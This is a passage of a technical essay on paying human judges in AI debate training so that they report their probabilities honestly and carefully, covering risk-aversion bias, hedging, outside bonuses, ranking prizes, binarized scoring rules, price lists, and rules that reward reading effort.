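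Cutting the payment reduces center bias, but it also encourages carelessness because a misreport then costs the judge less. With a maximum payment of $1, a report ten points away from the judge's belief costs only 1 cent on average. Few judges will bother to distinguish 80 percent from 70 for one cent, let alone reread a difficult passage.

That trade-off depends on exponential utility. Suppose instead that the judge's utility is the square root of the payment and they consider no other wealth. Doubling the maximum payment multiplies the utility of every result by √2, so the ranking of the reports stays the same. A judge who believes 80 percent reports about 74 percent whether the maximum is $1 or $1,000. Cutting the payment therefore weakens the judge's motive to be careful without reducing the bias.

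Armantier and Treich attribute the difference to two effects of a larger payment. The judge is richer whatever happens, which can make them more willing to take risks, but the two possible payoffs are also further apart, which makes the risk larger. Under exponential utility, wealth doesn't affect willingness to take risks, so the larger risk increases center bias. Under square-root utility, the two effects cancel. For some other utility functions, the wealth effect is stronger, and larger payments reduce center bias. Which effect is stronger depends on how relative risk aversion, a person's dislike of gambling a given *share* of their money, changes with income. Center bias grows with the payment if relative risk aversion rises with income, and shrinks if it falls.

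The best report depends largely on whether the judge considers the payment on its own or as an addition to their savings. A judge with square-root utility who counts $100 of savings and can earn up to $10 would report nearly 80 percent. With any ordinary utility function and some savings, the report approaches the belief as the payment approaches zero, although Armantier and Treich give an example in which cutting the payment at first makes the bias worse. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller cite experiments in which people were clearly risk-averse about small gambles. This suggests that many judges would consider a $10 payment on its own, so a trainer can't assume that small stakes make them risk-neutral.

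A fixed fee on top of the score may be a cheaper way to reduce the bias. The fee has no effect under exponential utility, but many people become more willing to risk a given sum, such as $5, as they get richer. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller proved that for such people the fee brings the best report closer to the belief. A judge who earns an hourly wage plus a modest scored bonus should therefore shade their reports less than one whose whole income depends on the score.

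### Why no single formula in dollars suits everyone

A trainer who knew each judge's utility function could adjust the payments to suit it. If the trainer doesn't know it, no formula that pays a set sum for each report and outcome can get everyone to report their exact probabilities. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* proves that a rule proper for every degree of exponential risk aversion can reveal at most whether a judge's belief is above or below 50 percent.

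The proof starts with an extremely cautious judge who considers only the smaller of the two possible payments. If some report had a better worst case than the others, this judge would choose it whatever they believed, so all reports between 0 and 100 percent must have the same worst case. Among reports that pay this minimum when the claim is false, every judge prefers the one that pays most when it is true, and the same holds with true and false swapped. This leaves at most two different bets, one for each side of 50 percent. A trainer who wants finer information from judges with unknown attitudes to risk has to pay them another way, such as with chances of winning a fixed prize.

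Real judges may also depart from the theory in ways other than risk aversion. Some people act as though a likely event were less likely than they believe, and an unlikely one more likely. They may report the weight they give the event when making decisions instead of their belief, even when the stakes are small. Others are ambiguity averse, meaning they avoid bets whose odds they can't determine. In most debates the judge can't determine the odds, and a report of 50 percent is the only one that pays the same whatever the truth. Armantier and Treich show that in a standard model, ambiguity aversion strengthens the center bias that risk aversion produces.

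### Several reports on related subclaims

So far the judge has made one report and had no other money at stake. When other earnings depend on the same facts, the judge can hedge by choosing reports that even out their total income.

A trainer can create this situation by paying for many subclaims. Suppose ten subclaims all depend on which version of a library the live system runs, so they are all true or all false. The judge thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they are true, has a = 0.1, and can earn up to $10 on each. If the judge were paid for only one subclaim, the best report would be 72 percent. Ten payments that rise and fall together amount to one payment of up to $100, which raises k from 1 to 10 and lowers the best report on each subclaim to 56 percent. With two such subclaims, the best report is 67 percent.

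If the subclaims are independent, a judge with exponential utility can choose each report separately, because the expected utility of the total payment is a product of separate terms. Most real arguments fall between these extremes. The danger for debate training is that a debater whose subclaims rest on a shared assumption would receive a lower reward for each one, even if the judge found them all just as convincing. The debater would then learn to avoid such arguments for a reason unrelated to their quality.

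### A bonus that depends on the claim

A judge may also stand to gain from the claim itself. They might own shares in a company whose product the debaters are discussing, or have a side bet with a colleague. Let B be a sum that the judge receives only if the claim is true, and assume that the report can't affect whether it arrives. B then joins the payment on the true side of the balance condition, and under exponential utility the best report satisfies

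ln[q/(1 − q)] = ln[p/(1 − p)] − k(2q − 1) − aB.

The bonus, which the judge receives only if the claim is true, lowers the log-odds of the report by aB. The judge will already be better off if the claim is true, so they insure against its being false by reporting a lower probability, which raises their scoring-rule payment in that case. If the bonus is instead paid only when the claim is false, B changes sign and the judge reports too high a probability.

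The shift can cancel some center bias. If B is half of M, a judge who believes 25 percent reports honestly, because the bonus exactly offsets the difference between the two scored payments. The judge understates any belief between 25 and 100 percent. Once B is as large as M, the judge understates every belief except complete certainty.

Paying in chances of a prize does not solve this problem. Under a binarized scoring rule, a score of 0.84 means an 84 percent chance of winning a fixed prize, V, and no payment otherwise. With no outside bonus, a higher chance of the prize is better for any judge who prefers more money to less, so risk aversion causes no center bias. But the bonus changes how much the prize is worth. Winning it adds u(B + V) − u(B) to the judge's utility if the claim is true, and u(V) − u(0) if it is false. For a risk-averse judge the first amount is smaller, because the prize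 then comes on top of the bonus. Under exponential utility it is smaller by a factor of e^(−aB), and the best report satisfies

ln[q/(1 − q)] = ln[p/(1 − p)] − aB.

The term with k has disappeared, but the full shift from the bonus remains. For a judge with a = 0.1 who believes the probability is 80 percent, the best reports are as follows.

| Bonus if the claim is true | Quadratic payment of up to $10 | Chance of a $10 prize |
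|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 80% |
| $10 | 56% | 60% |
| $20 | 40% | 35% |

With a $20 bonus, a judge who is fairly confident that the claim is true should report that it is probably false. The chance-based payment does slightly worse here because it lacks the pull towards 50 percent that partly limits this shift in the report.

The distortion is even greater when the judge can choose the size of the side bet. Armantier and Treich analyze a person who makes a scored report and can also bet some cash on the event. Over a range of beliefs, the best report stays the same. Suppose the judge has $10 to bet at even odds and a = 0.1, and the trainer pays for the report by the quadratic rule. For every belief from 50 to 88 percent, the best report is 50 percent. A judge who believes 80 percent bets $6.93 on the claim and reports 50 percent, which guarantees the same payment whether or not the claim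 is true. The size of the bet reveals the judge's belief, but a trainer who sees only the report learns almost nothing about it. A judge who can trade in a prediction market on the same question would be in this position.

### Paying for a verdict and a probability together

Many trainers will want both a verdict and a probability, and may plan to pay for each. The verdict payment then acts as the bonus B in the table. A judge who has declared the claim true and will get $10 for being right is in the B = $10 case, and reports 56 percent instead of 72.

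*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to pay for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random. The judge can then never collect both payments, so can't use one to hedge the other. In *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2026) assume this remedy is in place and show that another distortion can remain, even for a judge who doesn't mind risk, because the payment for the probability can make it profitable to give the wrong verdict.

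Suppose a debate has four possible answers, and the judge gives them probabilities of 40, 30, 30 and 0 percent. The trainer pays $5 for a correct verdict, then asks the judge how likely the verdict is to be correct and pays up to $10 for that report under the quadratic rule. If the judge picks the first answer and honestly reports 40 percent, they earn an average of $2.00 for the verdict and $7.60 for the report, or $9.60 in total. If they instead pick the answer they know is wrong and report 0 percent, they earn nothing for the verdict but are certain to earn $10 for the report. Paying for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random, halves both average totals, so picking the wrong answer still earns more.

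The quadratic rule causes this because it pays well for certainty of any kind, including certainty of being wrong. Pęski and Stewart show that a price-list method avoids the problem here. The judge reports a probability q, and the trainer draws a number z at random between 0 and 1. If q is at least z, the judge wins a prize if their verdict is right. Otherwise they win the same prize with chance z. An honest judge wins with an average probability of

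q × q + (1 − q²)/2 = (1 + q²)/2.

The report is worth more as q, the judge's probability that the chosen answer is right, rises. The judge therefore does best by choosing the answer they think most likely to be right, which is also the best verdict. With a $10 prize, the report is worth $5.80 if they choose the answer with a 40 percent chance of being right and $5.00 if they choose the one with no chance.

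For other questions, no payment method works. If a judge only slightly prefers one verdict, a payment for the follow-up question that favors another verdict will change the judge's choice. To avoid this, the follow-up question must, roughly speaking, ask how well the judge expects to do by the standard that already determines the verdict payment. When only the correct answer earns a reward, "How likely is your answer to be right?" meets this condition. If a near miss also earns partial credit, the same question generally fails, because the answer with the highest expected reward may not be the one most likely to be exactly right. A trainer can still ask how much the judge expects to lose by not knowing the best answer. Pęski and Stewart prove that a trainer can always pay for that report without distorting the original choice.

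The same difficulty arises with a batch of verdicts. A trainer can pay judges for stating how many subclaims they expect to have judged correctly, but paying them for stating the probability that they got at least a certain number right will distort the verdicts. Pęski and Stewart give the extreme case of a test that asks one four-choice question four times. Someone who gives a different answer each time is sure to get exactly one right, so they can report with certainty that they got at least one. But someone who wants the highest expected score should give the answer they think most likely all four times.

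Surprising judges with the probability question after the verdict works only once, because paid judges assess many debates and will soon expect it. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) study the related problem of asking several belief questions after one choice in *How to Ask for Belief Statistics without Distortion?*

A debate between two answers avoids most of these complications. The trainer can ask for the probability that one fixed answer is correct, whichever verdict the judge gives, so the verdict doesn't affect the payment for the probability. Picking either the verdict or the probability at random and paying only for that one removes the remaining reason to hedge. Often the trainer doesn't need a separate verdict, because a probability above or below 50 percent already shows which answer the judge favors.

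### Paying for one report chosen at random

Random selection also works for a long list of subclaims. The trainer collects every report, then draws one at random and pays only for that one. With ten reports, expected utility is the average of ten terms, and each report affects only one of them. The judge therefore does best by treating each subclaim as though it were the only one. Assumptions shared between subclaims no longer give the judge a reason to hedge, because the judge is never paid for more than one report.

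This reasoning assumes that the judge considers each possible draw separately. A judge who sees the whole list as a single gamble might mix bold and cautious reports to get a comfortable overall spread of payments. The judge must also believe that the draw is fair and that the trainer won't favor reports that turned out to earn small payments.

Random selection is also not enough when a later task depends on an earlier choice, as Pęski and Stewart note. In a recursive debate, for example, if the judge gives a subclaim a low probability, the debaters may break it into smaller ones, which the judge then has to assess. The judge could misreport a probability to steer the debate towards easier or more profitable questions. A trainer can avoid this by having different people judge the later subclaims.

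Nor does random selection remove outside bonuses. The trainer controls the draw but can't prevent the judge's shares from rising on the same day.

Paying for one report drawn at random also reduces the incentive for each report. If the trainer used to pay up to $10 for each of ten subclaims and now pays up to $10 for only one, the average cost of a ten-point misreport falls from 10 cents to 1. To restore the incentive, the trainer would have to pay up to $100 for the chosen report. But for the judge with a = 0.1, that raises k to 10, and the best report on an 80 percent belief falls to 56 percent. The judge would give the same report if paid for ten perfectly related subclaims, but would report 72 percent if paid separately for ten independent ones. With money payments, a random draw stops judges from hedging between reports but can make ordinary center bias worse. This is why experimenters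 often combine the draw with a separate remedy for that bias, payment in chances of a prize.

### Prizes for the top of a ranking

Apart from some outside bonuses, everything described so far makes a risk-averse judge too cautious. Prizes for the best score can have the opposite effect. Witkowski and Freeman (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that when only the top forecaster wins, people can often raise their chance of coming first by reporting more extreme beliefs than they hold.

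Suppose ten judges all think a claim is 70 percent likely to be true, and the one with the best quadratic score wins a prize, with ties broken at random. If everyone reports honestly, each has a 10 percent chance of winning. A judge who reports 71 percent beats the others whenever the claim is true, and so has a 70 percent chance of winning. The others have the same incentive to go higher, so reports climb towards 100 percent. Once the other nine have reported 100 percent, a judge who reports anything lower has a 30 percent chance of winning, because they win whenever the claim is false. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* describes this last strategy.

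That 2021 paper explains that a forecaster may back a surprising outcome because, if the likely one happens, everyone else will have predicted it too, and that this distortion is greater when there are fewer questions.

However, adding more questions does not guarantee honesty. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that the best forecaster may gain by reporting more moderate beliefs than they hold, however many events there are. A likely winner has the most to lose from bad luck, and moderate reports reduce its effect. So a prize based on ranking can lead weak forecasters to exaggerate and strong ones to be cautious. But Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will report almost truthfully if they are uncertain enough about the events and about which of them is better.

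The prize need not be money. Forecasters on the site Good Judgment Open could earn the title of "Superforecaster" by finishing in the top 2 percent with more than 100 predictions, and *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* notes that the title's prestige creates the same incentive as a cash prize. A leaderboard like the one in Michael and colleagues' debate study could also create this incentive. Witkowski and Freeman designed single-prize contests in which honest reporting is the best strategy, but the most accurate forecaster in these contests is only the most likely to win and may still lose.

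## Payment schemes meant to work for any attitude to risk

A risk-averse judge paid by the quadratic rule shades a report to bring the two possible payments closer together. If the only possible payments are $8 and nothing, the report can change only the chance of winning the $8, and anyone who likes money wants that chance to be as high as possible, however they feel about risk. Pęski and Stewart describe payment in chances of a fixed prize as standard in recent work on eliciting beliefs. Other remedies keep ordinary money payments and either measure the judge's dislike of risk or ask a question so simple that risk doesn't matter.

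### Turning the score into a chance of a prize

Under the binarized scoring rule, the judge goes through four steps:

1. The judge reports a probability, q.
2. The trainer reveals whether the claim is true and works out the squared error, which is (1 − q)² if it is true and q² if it is false.
3. A computer draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. The judge wins $8 if the draw is larger than the squared error, and nothing otherwise.

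*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) illustrates this with an $8 prize. If a judge reports 80 percent and the claim is true, the squared error is 0.04 and the judge has a 96 percent chance of winning. If the claim is false, the squared error is 0.64 and the chance is 36 percent. A judge who is 80 percent sure therefore has an overall chance of 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 36 = 84 percent, the highest that any report could give.

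| Report | Chance of $8 if true | Chance of $8 if false | Overall chance at a belief of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

If P is the overall chance of winning, the judge's expected utility is P × u($8) + (1 − P) × u($0). This rises with P as long as the judge prefers $8 to nothing. The shape of the utility function between $0 and $8 doesn't matter, because the judge always receives one or the other.

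The size of the prize doesn't affect the best report either. A trainer who pays for only one report in ten can therefore restore the incentive by raising the prize from $10 to $100, without the extra bias toward the center that larger money payments can cause.

In 1961, Smith suggested paying people in lottery tickets. Savage recommended this in 1971, along with the simpler remedy of keeping payments small. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009), Hossain and Okui named the scheme and extended it to other kinds of report. For instance, a trainer who wants to learn how many subclaims a judge expects to be true can score the judge by the squared gap between the judge's number and the actual count.

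The logarithmic rule works this way only if the trainer limits the range of reports, because, as Healy notes, unlimited penalties can't be rescaled into chances between 0 and 100 percent.

Judges may still dislike being paid this way. For the earlier judge with risk aversion a = 0.1 per dollar, who is 80 percent sure and reports honestly, a quadratic payment of up to $10 and the matching chance of a $10 prize both average $8.40. But this judge would accept as little as a guaranteed $8.08 in place of the quadratic payment and $7.57 in place of the chance at the prize, because winning all or nothing is a bigger gamble. The trainer may have to offer more to recruit judges, although the risk averages out for someone who judges many claims.

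### Two random numbers instead of a formula

Most people find squared errors hard to follow. In *Paired-Uniform Scoring*, Wilson and Vespa replace them with two random numbers. The judge picks a number from 0 to 100 to say how likely the claim is to be true, and a computer draws two numbers from the same range. If the claim is true, the judge wins when their number is larger than at least one draw. If it is false, they win when their number is smaller than at least one draw.

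A judge who picks 80 loses on a true claim only if both draws are above 80, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. On a false claim, they lose if both draws are below 80, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time. The chances of winning are again 96 percent on a true claim and 36 percent on a false one, and the equivalence holds for every report.

The sample instructions in *Paired-Uniform Scoring* tell people that they win if their number is larger than "either" of the two draws, which some readers will take to mean both. A judge who reads it that way and is 80 percent sure would expect to win 52 percent of the time by picking 80 and 80 percent of the time by picking 100. The instructions should say "at least one" so that exaggeration doesn't look profitable.

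Wilson and Vespa also give a version that needs only a pencil and two ten-sided dice. The judge circles one of 11 intervals, numbered from 0 to 10. The lowest is 0 to 5 percent, the highest is 95 to 100, and the nine between them are each 10 points wide. If the claim is true, the judge wins when at least one die rolls no higher than the interval's number. If it is false, the judge wins when at least one die rolls higher than that number. The best choice is always the interval that contains the judge's belief. This version would suit the final question of a debate, but not small subclaims, because it doesn't distinguish 96 percent from 99.9.

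### The assumption behind the binarized rule

To see that honesty is best, a judge who is 80 percent sure has to treat "96 percent if true, 36 percent if false" as a single 84 percent chance. The 80 percent is the judge's own belief, while the trainer sets the 96 and 36 percent. The judge must multiply the two kinds of probability together as if they were alike, which Healy calls subjective-objective reduction. Healy proves that anyone who would report honestly under every rescaled version of the binarized quadratic rule must combine probabilities this way.

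Someone who doesn't weight the outcomes by their probabilities may just compare the two columns of the table. Danz and colleagues point out that reporting 70 percent instead of 80 lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the claim is true and raises it by 15 if it is false. For a judge who is 80 percent sure, the expected loss is 0.8 × 5 = 4 points and the expected gain is 0.2 × 15 = 3, so the change is a mistake, though it looks attractive without the weighting. The temptation is greater for a judge who is 99 percent sure. Reporting 89 instead raises the chance of winning from 2 to 21 percent if the claim is false and lowers it only from 99.99 to 98.79 percent if it is true.

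A judge may also dislike not knowing which of the two chances they will get. If they are as cautious about chances as they are about money, center bias returns. Suppose they value each chance by its square root, so that a 36 percent chance counts as 0.6 and a 96 percent chance as 0.98. With a belief of 80 percent, their best report is about 74 percent, the same as for the earlier judge with square-root utility who was paid in dollars.

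The binarized rule does not require expected utility theory. Hossain and Okui prove that it also works under some rival theories of choice, including prospect theory, provided that the judge's beliefs behave like probabilities. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* also identifies people who don't maximize expected utility but would still report honestly. Experiments have to establish whether real judges do the multiplication or act as if they had.

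### A list of simple choices

The price-list method replaces the multiplication with a series of choices. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, suggests presenting it as 100 questions, one of which the trainer will pick at random and carry out. With an $8 prize, the list looks like this:

| Row | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 if the claim is true | 1% chance of $8 |
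| 2 | $8 if the claim is true | 2% chance of $8 |
| … | … | … |
| 80 | $8 if the claim is true | 80% chance of $8 |
| … | … | … |
| 100 | $8 if the claim is true | 100% chance of $8 |

A judge who is 80 percent sure prefers option A up to row 79, finds the two equally good in row 80, and prefers option B from row 81. The judge states the row where they would switch, and the computer uses it to fill in the answers to all 100 questions. If the trainer then draws row 60, the judge gets option A, which pays $8 if the claim is true. If the trainer draws row 90, the judge gets option B, a 90 percent chance of $8 whether or not the claim is true.

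Suppose the judge is 80 percent sure but claims to be only 70 percent sure. If the trainer draws row 75, the judge gets a 75 percent chance of the prize instead of a bet they think has an 80 percent chance of winning it. In most other rows the lie changes nothing, and it never gives them an option they prefer.

The method is related to one that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964 for finding the price a person puts on a good. Grether adapted it to probabilities in 1981, and Karni analyzed it formally in 2009. In the most direct form, described earlier for verdicts, the judge states a number and the computer draws another to compare with it.

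Schotter and Trevino explain that Karni's method is equivalent to an auction in which the price is a chance of winning that climbs from 0 to 100 percent. The judge should stay in until the price reaches their belief. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* calls Karni's method the "declarative" form and the auction the "clock" form. In *Belief Elicitation with a Synchronized Lottery Choice Menu*, Holt and Smith use a two-stage menu to find the exact point at which a judge is indifferent. All three forms give the judge the same reason to be honest, though they present the choice differently.

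### Why the list assumes less

With the list, a judge only has to know which option they prefer in each row. Whichever row the trainer draws, an honest answer gets the judge their preferred option, while a dishonest one gets them that option or a worse one. The judge therefore doesn't need to estimate how likely each row is or multiply any probabilities. They only have to avoid any plan that is never better than another and sometimes worse, a requirement known as statewise dominance.

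Healy shows that anyone who combines probabilities as the binarized rule requires will also respect statewise dominance, but the reverse need not hold. The list therefore works for everyone who would be honest under all the binarized quadratic rules, and for some others too. *Belief Elicitation Using Binary-Choice Lists*, a recent seminar paper, extends the comparison, finding that under broad conditions such lists need assumptions no stronger than those of any scoring rule that reveals the same information.

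The list is a scoring rule presented in another way. A report of 80 percent gives the judge a 98 percent chance of the prize if the claim is true and an 18 percent chance if it is false. If a trainer showed the judge those two figures, the judge would again have to multiply probabilities.

The list's advantage depends partly on how we define a belief. Healy defines it as the stated chance of winning a prize that the judge finds exactly as attractive as winning the same prize if the claim is true. By that definition the switching row is the belief, and the list only has to give the judge an incentive to report it honestly. But ambiguity-averse people, who prefer known odds, will switch away from the bet on the claim too early.

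The judge who is 80 percent sure but values chances by their square roots would value Option A at 0.8 × √1 + 0.2 × √0 = 0.8, because it is certain to pay if the claim is true and certain not to if it is false. A stated chance z is worth √z to this judge, so they switch between the two at 64 percent, which is further from 80 than the 74 percent they would report under the binarized rule.

The phrasing of the bet also matters for such a judge. If option A pays $8 when the claim is *false*, the same judge switches at 4 percent, which implies a probability of 96 percent that the claim is true. Ambiguity aversion lowers the implied probability of whichever answer option A names, so a debater defending that answer would lose reward for no good reason. In a debate between two answers, the trainer can name one answer to half the judges and the other to the rest. In this example the two results average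 exactly 80 percent, but with other judges the average might only come close.

The dominance argument also holds only if judges treat each row as a separate choice. Healy warns that some people see the whole list as one choice and so answer differently. Putting each row on its own screen avoids this but is rarely practical. Healy's web guide, *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, recommends explaining the list in the opening instructions, leaving it off the decision screen, and having people type a single number. A judge would then do no more work per claim than under any other scheme.

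### The incentive in a price list

The uniform list needs a weaker assumption, but with the same prize it gives only half the incentive of the binarized quadratic rule. A judge who believes 80 percent and reports 70 lowers their overall chance of winning from 82 to 81.5 percent, which costs them 4 cents on average with an $8 prize. Under the binarized rule, the same misreport costs 8 cents. Doubling the list's prize would match that incentive without causing center bias, but it would also double what the trainer pays out.

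A trainer can instead choose where to concentrate the incentive by drawing some rows more often than others. Suppose half the draws come from rows 91 to 100 and half from the other 90 rows. A judge who is 99 percent sure but reports 90 then loses about 14 cents on average, compared with 3 cents when every row is equally likely and 6 under the binarized quadratic rule. This would suit small subclaims, where most beliefs are close to certainty. However, it nearly halves the incentive below 90 percent, including for subclaims the judge is almost sure are false. Healy adds that uneven draws are harder to explain and that people should feel every row might count.

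### Adjusting the payments or correcting the reports

A trainer who knows a judge's utility function can keep paying in money. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* credits Fang and colleagues with the general method of choosing payments whose *utility*, rather than dollar value, follows a proper rule. For the judge with a = 0.1 and a maximum payment of $10, the adjusted quadratic payments are as follows.

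| Report | Usual payment: true / false | Adjusted payment: true / false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7.50 / $7.50 | $6.43 / $6.43 |
| 70% | $9.10 / $5.10 | $8.56 / $3.89 |
| 80% | $9.60 / $3.60 | $9.34 / $2.58 |

The safe report of 50 percent now pays about a dollar less, which offsets this judge's risk aversion just enough that they do best by reporting 80 percent when they believe 80. But the adjustment works only for people with the same dislike of risk. Under the adjusted payments, a risk-neutral judge who believes 80 percent would do best to report about 90. So if a trainer overestimates a judge's risk aversion, the payments will encourage exaggeration instead of center bias.

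Another approach leaves the payments alone and corrects the reports afterwards. Schotter and Trevino describe the procedure that Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues introduced in 2009. The judge first reports on events with known probabilities, such as drawing a red ball from a bag in which 80 of the 100 balls are red, and is paid by the quadratic rule. If the judge reports 72 percent for that bag, the trainer will later interpret a report of 72 percent on a debate as a belief of 80 percent. The trainer uses many such answers to estimate both the judge's utility function and any tendency to give probabilities too much or too little weight in decisions. Andersen and colleagues proposed a related method that estimates attitudes to risk and beliefs together.

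Correction also magnifies small errors. In the earlier table of best reports, a very risk-averse judge with k = 5 reported 60 percent when they believed 80. The trainer would correct that judge's report of 60 percent to 80 and a report of 62 percent to 84, so rounding 62 to 60 creates an error of about four points. Correction fails altogether when different beliefs produce the same report, as with the judge who could place a side bet and reported 50 percent for any belief from 50 to 88.

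A more serious doubt is whether a correction based on balls in a bag applies to debates. A judge can count the balls but cannot calculate the odds that a debater is right, so an ambiguity-averse judge will shade reports on debates more than reports on the practice questions. The correction would then remove only part of the bias.

### Asking a coarser question

A trainer can avoid the problem of risk by asking for less information. Suppose the judge says whether a claim is more likely true than false, and gets $10 if they are right and nothing if they are wrong. A judge who is 60 percent sure the claim is true has a 60 percent chance of getting $10 if they answer "true" and a 40 percent chance if they answer "false", so anyone who prefers $10 to nothing will answer honestly.

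Schemes that pay a fixed sum for each report and outcome can't get every judge to give a finer answer than which side is more likely. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona study when such a scheme is proper, meaning only that no other report is better for the judge than the honest one. They prove that a scheme that is proper at every level of exponential risk aversion must take one of two forms. Either the report has no effect on the payment, or the judge gets a fixed higher sum when the side they called more likely is right and a fixed lower sum when it is wrong. (Reports of exactly 0 or 100 percent can carry an extra penalty for being wrong.) Under both forms, reports of 60, 75 and 90 percent earn the same, so the judge has no reason to choose carefully among them.

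The earlier argument about an extremely cautious judge shows that such a scheme can offer at most two different bets. The rest of the proof shows that the two bets must mirror each other. Suppose the trainer pays $10 for correctly answering "true" and $12 for correctly answering "false", and the judge believes "true" is correct with probability p. A risk-neutral judge answers "true" only if 10p is more than 12(1 − p), so only if p is above about 55 percent. An extremely cautious judge cares almost entirely about avoiding a payment of zero, and so answers "true" whenever p is above 50 percent. The two judges switch answers at the same probability only if the prizes are equal, in which case both switch at 50 percent.

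Adding a third option with a fixed payment fails for the same reason. If judges can take a sure $7.50 instead of a $10 bet on either side, a risk-neutral judge switches at 25 and 75 percent, but the judge with a = 0.1 switches at about 17 and 83 percent. The trainer therefore can't tell what range of beliefs a choice implies.

If a 75 percent chance of $10 replaces the sure $7.50, every option is a chance of the same prize, and anyone who wants the best chance of winning switches at 25 and 75 percent. Liu and Saona's theorem doesn't rule this out, because their proof relies on the most cautious judge comparing the worst payments that different reports could bring. Under the binarized rule, every report between 0 and 100 percent might leave the judge with nothing, so the worst payment is the same for all of them and even this judge has to choose by the chance of winning. Liu and Saona credit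 Lambert with showing in 2011 that random draws between fixed prizes can reveal exact probabilities for broad classes of people.

A few options are enough if the trainer only needs a rough answer. Healy's *Incentive Compatible Experiments* describes a single choice between $10 if the claim is true, $10 if it is false, and a two-thirds chance of $10 either way. The choice shows whether the judge's belief is above two thirds, below one third or in between. If the trainer wants a scale in steps of 10 percent, the binarized quadratic rule always makes the step nearest to the judge's belief the best report. Healy reports that the quadratic rule is the only proper rule that does this, apart from rescaled versions of it.

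Combining coarse answers from many judges doesn't necessarily produce a fine-grained one. If 100 judges each think a claim is 60 percent likely, they will all answer "true", just as they would if they were certain.

### What each scheme requires

All these schemes assume that the judge has no stake in the claim. A risk-averse judge who will receive a $10 bonus if the claim is true gives the same distorted answer of 60 percent on a price list as under the binarized rule. Hossain and Okui cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can reveal the probability in such a case unless the trainer knows the judge's utility function completely. If a scheme uses a random draw, the judge must also trust the draw. Healy recommends a physical device such as a bingo cage. If the judges work online, the trainer could use the digits of a public lottery drawn after they report.

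| Scheme | Main assumption | Resolution | Burden on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarized rule | The judge multiplies their own belief by the stated odds | Any probability | One number; must follow a formula or two random draws |
| Price list | The judge prefers the better option in every row and doesn't favor known odds over unknown ones | Usually 1 percentage point | One switching point; must understand a list of 100 choices |
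| Money payments fitted to the judge | The trainer knows the judge's utility function | Any probability | One number, after a test of attitudes to risk |
| Reports corrected afterwards | The judge treats debates like events with known odds | Any probability, with small errors magnified | One number, after a set of practice questions |
| "More likely true than false?" for a fixed sum | The judge prefers more money to less | Above or below 50% | One choice between two answers |
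| Two bets and a stated chance of the same prize | The judge wants the best chance of the prize and doesn't favor known odds over unknown ones | Three bands | One choice among three options |

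## Payments that reward careful work as well as honesty

Every strictly proper rule rewards honesty, but some reward care far more than others. Under the quadratic rule, a judge who skips the debate and reports 50 percent earns $7.50 out of a possible $10. The report is honest, since the judge has no idea which side is right. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) quotes Matheson and Winkler, who wrote in 1976 that scoring rules should encourage "careful assessments" as well as honesty.

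### When reading is worth the judge's time

Economists model a judge who starts with a belief, called the prior, and can spend time and effort reading to form a better-informed one. The judge reads if they expect the increase in their payment to be worth more to them than the time and effort.

Suppose a judge's prior is 50 percent, and reading a debate will move them to either 90 or 10 percent with equal chance. Under the quadratic rule, an honest judge with belief p expects a score of 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 before reading and 0.91 afterwards, whichever way the debate goes. If the judge is paid $10 times the score, reading raises their expected payment by $1.60. A judge who values their time at $15 an hour will read the debate if it takes up to about six minutes and skip it if it takes longer.

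Under this rule, the gain always equals the variance of the judge's belief after reading, which is 0.4² here. A debate that moves the judge half as far produces a quarter of the gain. Reading a debate that would leave the judge at 60 or 40 percent earns them 10 cents, so they have the least reason to read the debates that are hardest to decide.

Paying for only one report, chosen at random, further reduces the reward for careful work. With ten debates and one payment of up to $10, the gain from reading each debate falls to 16 cents, but reading takes as long as before. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), evaluators classified five candidates, and one evaluator in ten received a bonus based on one candidate. The bonus was $7 for a correct classification and 50 cents for a wrong one, so classifying a candidate correctly raised an evaluator's pay by only 13 cents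 on average.

### The bet that rewards effort most

In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) looked for the proper rule that makes reading most valuable when every payment must stay within a fixed range. The best rule is a bet for or against the prior. If the prior is 50 percent, the trainer pays $10 for picking the right side and nothing for the wrong one, as in the "more likely true than false?" question described earlier.

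In the example, a judge who hasn't read the debate expects $5.00 from this bet, and one who has read it expects $9.00. Reading is worth $4.00 instead of $1.60. The trainer also pays the careful judge less on average, $9.00 instead of $9.10.

The judge's expected gain from reading is the average height of G, the curve of expected earnings, at the beliefs the judge might hold afterward, minus its height at the prior. The curve can bend only a limited amount. The quadratic rule spreads that bend evenly, while the bet puts all of it at the prior, making the curve a V.

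For a different prior, the V moves. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) writes out the two options for priors below one half. At 20 percent, the judge chooses between $10 if the claim is true and $2.50 if it is false. Both are worth $2.00 to someone who hasn't read the debate, so any evidence makes one of them the better choice. As a share of the maximum payment, the gain from reading is

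E[max(Q − prior, 0)] / max(prior, 1 − prior),

where Q is the judge's belief after reading and E means the average over its possible values. In the first example this is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The trainer needs to know the prior to set up the bet, but not how persuasive the debate will be.

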